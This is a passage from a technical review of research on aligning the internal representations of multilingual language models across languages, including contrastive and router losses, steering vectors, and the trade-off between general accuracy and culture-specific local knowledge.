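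Liu and Niehues report that transfer languages in non-Latin scripts gained only 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.5 overall. They attribute this to tokenizers that split these languages into poor units, so averaging over tokens captures the meaning badly. But four of the five languages in this group (Greek, Hindi, Thai and Urdu) were not aligned, and unaligned languages as a whole gained only 0.4 points on average. Japanese, the only non-Latin language they aligned, gained 0.7 points in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen, more than Tagalog (0.5 and 0.4), which uses Latin script. So this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of script.

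### Which layer to align, and what happens with longer texts

Liu and Niehues also applied the contrastive loss at other layers of Llama, which has 32. The table gives F1 for slot filling in the fifteen transfer languages, and COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, for translation from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian.

| Layer with the contrastive loss | Slot filling | Translation |
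|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.6 |
| 8 | 58.0 | 80.1 |
| 16 | 61.7 | 80.7 |
| 32 | 62.0 | 80.2 |

Aligning the model at layer 8 made it worse at slot filling than no alignment at all. It also improved retrieval only a little at any depth of the model. Liu and Niehues suggest this is probably because the early layers process basic features of the text and not yet its meaning. For slot filling, aligning at the last layer worked slightly better than aligning at the middle one, although the gains varied more between languages.

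Alignment at layer 16 improved retrieval at that layer and in several earlier ones, whereas alignment at layer 32 improved it mostly in the last layer. Slot filling improved as much with alignment at layer 32 as at layer 16. This is some evidence against the idea that models transfer better because their middle layers come to represent different languages more similarly.

The method did worse on longer texts. In a third task, Llama had to list in JSON the names in passages averaging more than 150 tokens in English. The five transfer languages gained 0.5 points on average, but the three languages with task data lost 1.0, mostly because Chinese fell by 2.2. The gap between the two groups shrank from 4.1 points to 2.6, but two thirds of the reduction came from the stronger languages getting worse. Liu and Niehues suggest that a training loss computed on whole sentences doesn't suit long passages.

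### What the same training does without the alignment loss

The measured gain from alignment training depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Alignment training uses parallel text, and a model can also learn from that text through ordinary next-token prediction. In *AlignX*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five decoder models on translations among ten languages, with a contrastive loss at an intermediate layer, and then fine-tuned them on instructions. They report translation improvements of 0.43 to 4.76 BLEU points over the original models. Training on the same data without the alignment losses produced most of that improvement.

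| Model | Original | Same training, no alignment losses | With alignment losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.16 | 11.93 | 12.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.44 | 14.11 | 14.04 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.86 | 8.47 | 8.63 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 7.76 | 11.55 | 12.52 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 20.32 | 20.94 | 20.75 |

The models improved on the originals by an average of 3.1 points, but the alignment losses contributed only about 0.2 of that, and two of the five models did slightly better without them. LLaMA 2 gained the most, mainly in translation into languages it had handled badly, such as Greek, where its score rose from 2.74 to 4.22.

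Bu and colleagues also used a second loss that trains the last layer to keep languages distinguishable. In a smaller test with LLaMA 7B and five European languages, the model trained with only the contrastive loss wrote 12.6% of its translations in the wrong language, compared with 4.2% for the model trained with both losses. Removing only the contrastive loss lowered scores by 0.8 points on a test of truthful answers and by 1.2 BLEU points on translation between non-English languages. It made almost no difference to inference or sentence completion.

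*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) retested Liu and Niehues's method on a larger model and found a clearer effect. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on instructions in seven languages, with and without a contrastive loss at layer 24 of 48. On a multilingual version of MMLU, instruction training alone raised accuracy over the original model by an average of 0.9 points in six languages other than English, and adding the contrastive loss raised the gain to 2.3 points. The loss therefore seems to add about 1.4 points, similar to the effect on slot filling in Llama, though using it also meant training on extra parallel text from FLORES-200. The average excludes English, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the training closed.

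Steering Gemma towards English gained only 0.3 points in the same experiment. On this test, then, training was the more effective of the two.

### Aligning the router instead of the hidden states

A decoder has no single vector that stands for a whole sentence, and averaging the hidden states of its tokens can cancel out features that point in different directions. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, therefore aligned a different quantity. Their models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router picks a few experts and gives each of them a weight. The average of these weights over a sentence, $\bar p$, shows how much the sentence uses each expert. The loss compares the averages for an English sentence and its translation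 over a set $M$ of middle layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}D_{\text{KL}}\left(\bar p_{\text{en},\ell}\,\|\,\bar p_{\text{other},\ell}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sentences use the experts in the same proportions. Bandarkar and colleagues added this divergence to the ordinary next-token loss and adjusted the model only through the non-English sentence, so that other languages moved towards English rather than English towards them.

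The experiments covered four models and seven languages, in 14 combinations, with 200,000 training samples per language. Ordinary training on the same text raised the average benchmark score by 2.9 points over the original models. The router loss added another 0.9 points on average, helping in 13 combinations and making no difference in the other. The largest gain was 2.1 points, for Kyrgyz in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router loss also made hidden states more similar to the English ones, as measured by a form of CKA.

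Bandarkar and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that alignment improves performance in other languages. The comparison with ordinary training is fair and the effect is in a consistent direction, so the router loss probably helps. But the loss changed both which experts the models used and how similar their hidden states were, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

One test aligned hidden states directly, with a loss that raised the cosine similarity between translations. In Marco-Nano, the average score rose from 26.1 to 26.3 for Sinhala and fell from 37.4 to 36.9 for Hungarian. With the router loss, the scores were 26.8 for Sinhala and 38.1 for Hungarian. This is close to a null result for hidden-state alignment in a recent decoder, but it comes from one small model and two languages, and the loss did not also push unrelated sentences apart, as the full contrastive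 loss does.

*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) avoids ordinary hidden states in another way. It uses a decoder that represents each word as a mixture of senses, and applies a contrastive loss to those mixtures and to a context vector.

### Alignment before fine-tuning an encoder

Veitsman and colleagues tested more combinations of losses than anyone else here, on an encoder, XLM-R base. They aligned it on one language pair at a time: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Korean–Kazakh, with 80,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs each. They had three losses that they could switch on or off:

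- a contrastive loss on sentences, like the one above;
- a contrastive loss on tokens, which pulls a token's hidden state towards the embeddings of words in the same pair of translated sentences and away from other words;
- the ordinary loss for filling in missing tokens.

Three switches with at least one on make seven combinations, so there were 28 aligned models. Veitsman and colleagues then trained each on English data for two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and sorting sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages. In one version, full fine-tuning, the task training could change every parameter. In the other, they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on the hidden states that alignment had produced.

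| Task | Full fine-tuning, no alignment | Change with alignment | Frozen encoder, no alignment | Change with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.72 | −0.03 to +0.04 | 0.63 | −0.09 to +0.10 |
| Topic of a sentence | 0.88 | −0.04 to +0.01 | 0.72 | −0.20 to +0.15 |

Alignment made little difference with full fine-tuning. With a frozen encoder, it could help or hurt substantially, depending more on the choice of loss than on the language pair. Every combination that included the sentence loss raised accuracy on sentence topics by 0.10 to 0.15, while the token loss alone lowered it by 0.06 to 0.20.

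With a frozen encoder, alignment raises the score on sentence topics from 0.72 to 0.87 at best, while full fine-tuning reaches 0.88 without alignment. Alignment taught the encoder something it could also have learned from ordinary training on English examples. It would be useful to someone who can't fine-tune the whole model, but it doesn't add a new ability.

The gain with a frozen encoder may also come from something other than aligning the languages. XLM-R learned to fill in missing tokens, which doesn't require the average of its hidden states to summarise a sentence well, but the sentence loss does require this. A contrastive loss on English sentences alone might have produced some of the same improvement. For tagging, the largest gains with a frozen encoder (0.10, in two of the four language pairs) came from models trained only to fill in missing tokens.

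Veitsman and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity and sentence retrieval are not enough to predict task performance. Their results for the sentence loss support this, because accuracy on sentence topics rose by at least 0.10 with a frozen encoder while the cosine between translations typically rose by about 0.01. They also cite the token loss, but it is weaker evidence because, used alone, it severely damaged retrieval and also lowered accuracy. Averaged over the four models, the share of Kazakh sentences with the English translation among their five nearest neighbours fell by 67 percentage points.

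### Do alignment and the task pull in different directions?

Veitsman and colleagues propose that the alignment loss and the task loss ask for incompatible changes to the parameters. To test this, they compared gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ against the gradient. A step that lowers the alignment loss therefore changes the task loss by about

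$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\approx-\eta\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

If the gradients of the alignment loss and the task loss point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and alignment training also helps with the task. If the dot product is negative, alignment training makes the model worse at the task. If the gradients are perpendicular, an alignment step has almost no effect on the task.

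The cosines between the two gradients were mostly close to zero. For sentence topics they ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, with the highest values, 0.12 to 0.18, in models trained with the sentence loss alone. For tagging, all but one were between −0.10 and 0.10, and more than half were negative. Sentence-level training therefore seems somewhat compatible with a sentence-level task and mostly irrelevant to a token-level one.

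Perpendicular gradients could reasonably explain the near-zero effects of full fine-tuning, but they aren't evidence of conflict, the word Veitsman and colleagues often use. The tagging results partly fit the theory. Japanese–Kazakh was the only pair with clearly positive cosines, and it gained the most from full fine-tuning. But the German–English model trained with the sentence and token losses had the only strong conflict, a cosine of −0.78, and its tagging accuracy still rose by 0.01. On sentence topics, English–Kazakh had the highest cosine (0.18) and no change in accuracy.

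Another limit is that Veitsman and colleagues computed these cosines after task training. By then the task loss is low and its gradient small, so the gradient's direction may be a poor guide to the thousands of earlier steps. A better test would record both gradients throughout training and check whether models with more conflict end up less accurate. Veitsman and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one encoder and one kind of contrastive loss.

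### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Liu and Niehues present alignment as a consistent improvement, and Veitsman and colleagues present it as unreliable, but their results are closer than this suggests. Gains of 1.5 and 1.8 points in F1 equal 0.015 and 0.018 on the scale that Veitsman and colleagues use, well inside the range they found with full fine-tuning. The results differ mainly in how steady the effect is and which languages benefit.

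The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between these results. Liu and Niehues aligned the languages with the weakest transfer, and most of the gain came from three of them. XLM-R already represented Spanish and English translations almost identically, and most of the nine languages it was tested on are widely used. Each published score is an average over all nine, so a five-point gain in Kazakh alone would have raised it by less than 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

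The order of training may matter too. Liu and Niehues alternated between training on the task and on alignment, so that task training couldn't gradually undo the alignment. Veitsman and colleagues did all the alignment first. Gaschi and colleagues tried both orders on encoders and found little difference on tagging. On natural language inference, XLM-R base scored 72.7 when alignment came first, 74.6 when the two ran together, and 74.0 with no alignment, which is weak evidence for training them together.

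Whether a task works on tokens or sentences does not fully explain whether alignment helps it. Slot filling picks out particular words, so by the gradient argument a loss on whole sentences should do little for it, yet it improved in both decoders. The type of model could be the reason. In a decoder, the same layers have to understand the request and write the answer, and Liu and Niehues aligned only the middle layer, which left the later layers free to handle individual words. Nobody has run the two designs on the same languages and tasks, so this is a guess.

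The clearest large gains come from a task that is almost the same as the alignment loss. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied two encoders that match captions with images by comparing their vectors. Retrieval was more than 30 points worse in low-resource languages such as Swahili than in high-resource ones. Removing the directions that identify the language from the final vectors changed retrieval in the low-resource languages by at most 1.5 points. Training the early layers to pull translations towards a common centre raised it by 9.6 points in one encoder and 17.1 in the other, without hurting the high-resource languages. Because these encoders retrieve by vector similarity, bringing translations together improves the score directly, but it may not help a model solve a maths problem in Swahili.

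## What can be lost when languages are pulled together?

Some questions have different right answers in different languages, because the language is a clue to where the speaker lives. Pulling hidden states from different languages together can weaken that clue. In the most direct test so far, four ways of aligning a model with English all made it slightly better at general knowledge and worse at questions about everyday life in other countries. Attempts to avoid this loss by aligning only some layers, tasks or directions have partly succeeded.

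### Why the loss can't recognise a legitimate difference

An American who asks in English which number to call for an ambulance should be told 911. Someone who asks in Japanese is probably in Japan, where the number is 119. The two questions are translations of each other, so alignment training pulls their hidden states together.

Suppose each hidden state in the middle layers has two coordinates, one for the topic and one for the country. When a user asks for the emergency number, the later layers answer 911 if the country coordinate is below 0.5 and 119 otherwise. The English question is at (1, 0) and the Japanese one at (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Training raises the similarity by moving the Japanese state towards (1, 0), and once its country coordinate drops below 0.5, the model gives Japanese speakers the American number.

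Now suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the same two hidden states lead to "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in Japanese. The cosine is again 0.71 and training moves the Japanese state in the same way, but here this corrects a mistake. The alignment loss depends only on the hidden states, not on which answer is right, so it is the same in both cases. Steering has the same problem. If Japanese hidden states partly encode "this person is in Japan", that information is part of the average difference between Japanese and English, and adding a vector towards English removes it.

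The problem is easier to see in methods that train on answers instead of hidden states. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, describe one that finds questions where the model's English and Japanese answers disagree. It translates the English answer into Japanese and marks it as preferred, with the original Japanese answer marked as rejected. On the ambulance question, this would train the model to prefer 911 to 119.

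Researchers who favour alignment have warned about its risks. Lim and colleagues found that steering towards English helps smaller models, but they caution against using English-centred methods beyond reasoning tasks because these might reinforce cultural and linguistic biases. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) warns that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate variation.

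Ravisankar and colleagues warn that using English hidden states to correct other languages could inflate the model's confidence and erase local knowledge. Their matching English patches left the model more confident in its corrected French answers than the control patches did. Higher confidence is good when the English answer is right, but on the ambulance question a similar patch could make the model more confident in the wrong number.

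In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that for some concepts, such as honorifics, no mapping between languages can preserve both a word's translation and its relations to neighbouring words. If so, improving alignment by one measure would worsen it by another, and there would be no single "aligned" state to aim for.

### Gains on general facts, losses on local ones

Han and colleagues, who applied the contrastive loss to Gemma 3 12B, also measured what the model lost through alignment. They tested general knowledge with Global MMLU and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. They removed the country from each BLEnD question, so the model had to infer it from the language. The tests were multiple-choice and covered Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, with 14,042 general questions and about 20,000 local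 ones per language.

The unaligned model scored 58.9% on Global MMLU and 47.6% on BLEnD. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Method | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards English | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Training on translated instructions | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| The same, with a contrastive loss at a middle layer | +2.3 | −2.7 |
| Training to prefer replies in the question's language | +1.9 | −3.4 |

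The contrastive loss barely changed scores on local knowledge in Spanish (−0.2 points) and Chinese (−0.5), but lowered them by 4.5 points in Arabic and 6.1 in Greek. On BLEnD questions where one answer was associated with the United States or Britain, all three trained models chose that answer more often than the unaligned model did. The errors therefore shifted towards answers associated with these countries and weren't just random.

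Alignment may not be the only cause of the loss. All three training methods used the same 6,000 English instructions and replies, machine-translated into the other languages, which probably teaches a model to write about the English-speaking world in Greek or Arabic. Han and colleagues also used a peak learning rate ten times higher for the last two methods than for plain instruction training, so larger changes to the parameters could explain some of the extra loss and some of the extra gain.

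The gains may also be slightly overstated. Han and colleagues counted all of Global MMLU as universal knowledge, but annotators have labelled only some of its questions culture-agnostic.

### Is the local knowledge erased or just not used?

A model may have learned a local fact and still leave it out of its answer. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered in Japanese that pumpkins are orange, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

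To measure this gap, they gave seven models questions with two answer options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. Some questions were in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", while others were in the local language and didn't mention a country. Accuracy was higher on the English questions that named the country, by 35 points in Gemma 2 9B, 22 in Gemma 2 27B, 37 in Llama 3.1 8B and 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. Even one word from the culture, such as the name of a local dish or currency, closed much of the gap.

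The gap shows that these models often leave local knowledge unused, but it doesn't show that alignment causes this, because they had not gone through any extra alignment. Naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

Veselovsky and colleagues then replaced the sentence with a vector, the average difference between hidden states with and without the country. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of local answers on questions about cities rose from 43% to 80% with the best vector and to 100% when the prompt named the country. On CulturalBench, which asks about actual customs, the share rose from 75% to only 78% with the vector and to 86% when the prompt named the country. One option was always American, so the vector's effect may have come partly from pushing the model away from American answers, but the improvement was similar when every option came from a different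 culture.

Han and colleagues used the same kind of vector to test whether alignment had erased local knowledge or only suppressed it. When they added it at layer 28 of 48, the model trained to prefer replies in the question's language rose from 44.3% to 51.9% on BLEnD, and the unaligned model rose from 47.6% to 55.3%. Because the aligned model with the vector scored well above the unaligned model without it, they conclude that the knowledge is suppressed and partly recoverable. But both models gained about 7.6 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 3.4 points. The vector brought out knowledge that neither model had been using and did not reduce the loss caused by alignment.

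Local knowledge may also be easier to reach through the local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages on general questions and on local ones, each in English and in the local language. To compare questions of different difficulty, they estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model, type of question and language. The probability of a right answer is $\sigma(\theta-b)$, where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The advantage of the local language on local knowledge is then

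$$(\theta_{\text{local questions}}^{\text{local language}}-\theta_{\text{local questions}}^{\text{English}})-(\theta_{\text{general questions}}^{\text{local language}}-\theta_{\text{general questions}}^{\text{English}})$$

The second bracket measures how much better or worse the model handles the language in general. It was negative in every case shown, so the model always did better on general questions in English, but the whole expression was positive in 98% of cases. For Telugu and Nepali, the second bracket averaged −1.22 and the first −0.27. At those averages, a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have a 41% chance in Telugu if the question were general and a 64% chance if it were local.

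Part of this advantage could come from translation. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions a little harder, the general questions would be harder in the local language and the local questions harder in English, which would push the result in the direction that Zhang and colleagues found. Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions and kept only the good ones, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

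GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered most local questions better in the local language than in English. Pulling such models towards English could therefore remove more local knowledge than it would from weaker models. *x1* (2026) reports that larger models have a smaller gap between languages in maths but still do better on cultural tasks when they reason in the culture's language.

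### Can alignment be selective?

Designers of a selective method have to decide which differences between languages to keep, and the user's language is only a rough guide to the right answer. For example, someone in Chicago who asks in Japanese for the emergency number needs 911. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) study this kind of mistake in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. In their example, a model has information that its user is British, but it answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They trained three models to give the answer that was shared by most of eight languages, with no special role for English. On a score where 1 means that all languages agree, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5 3B and by 0.07 to 0.08 in two larger models. The training largely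 preserved cultural knowledge.

Han and colleagues tried limiting the intervention to particular layers. The vector towards English worked best at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28. The two vectors were also closest to perpendicular at layer 28, so they should interfere least there. The table shows the results for the unaligned Gemma 3 12B.

| Vector added | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
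| None | 58.9% | 47.6% |
| English, layer 20 | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Local, layer 20 | 58.9% | 48.7% |
| Local, layer 28 | 59.2% | 55.3% |
| English at layer 20 and local at layer 28 | 59.4% | 55.4% |

Both scores rose, so the combination avoids the trade-off in this model. But nearly all of the gain came from the local vector, and adding the English one raised each score by only 0.2 points. The local vector was also derived from 100 BLEnD questions that were held out from the test but had the same format. In the model trained with the contrastive loss, the combination left the general knowledge score unchanged at 61.2%.

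Choosing a layer may be harder in practice. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) found average gains of less than half a point from cultural steering, and no single layer suited every country and task. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that a classifier could identify which of 22 countries a statement was about from every layer of Gemma 2 9B, though more accurately from later ones. Aligning only the middle layers could therefore still disturb cultural information.

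Another option is to train only on questions whose answers don't depend on culture. Qi and colleagues did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, training them to rank answers in the same order in English and another language. Accuracy on the factual questions rose by 11 to 15 points. On GeoMLAMA, a test of local facts, the same kind of training produced small gains and losses, the largest of which was a loss of 2.6 points.

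Qi and colleagues also looked separately at questions whose right answer differs between languages, and Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on them rose by 0.5 points in Chinese and 1.7 in Persian. The 100 questions for Chinese and 60 for Persian were too few to detect a loss of the size that Han and colleagues measured. When the models had to write their own answers to BLEnD questions, accuracy outside English fell in six of nine combinations of model and training data, by up to 4.3 points. Limiting the training data therefore seems to prevent most of the damage, but the evidence is weaker for open-ended answers.

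They also tested the linear map towards English that Wang and colleagues proposed. When fitted on the factual questions, it lowered accuracy on GeoMLAMA by 11 to 15 points. In Aya it also lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 16 points, so it probably damaged that model in general and not just its local knowledge.

The direction of transfer can also vary. In an example from *Exploring Cross-lingual Latent Transplantation* (2024), copying activations from a Chinese run into an English one corrected Llama 2's answer to a cultural question. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) proposes using as the reference whichever language the model answers more consistently in, whether English or the local language.

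Punglia and colleagues instead limited how many directions they removed from the hidden states. They tried 37 settings on Qwen2.5-7B with maths problems in eleven languages. The setting with the highest accuracy raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers that were both correct and in the language of the problem fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The only improvement in that share came from removing a single direction, which raised it to 64.2%. Part of this 1.6-point gain could be luck, since it was the best of 37 settings on the same test, and maths problems can't show whether local knowledge survives.
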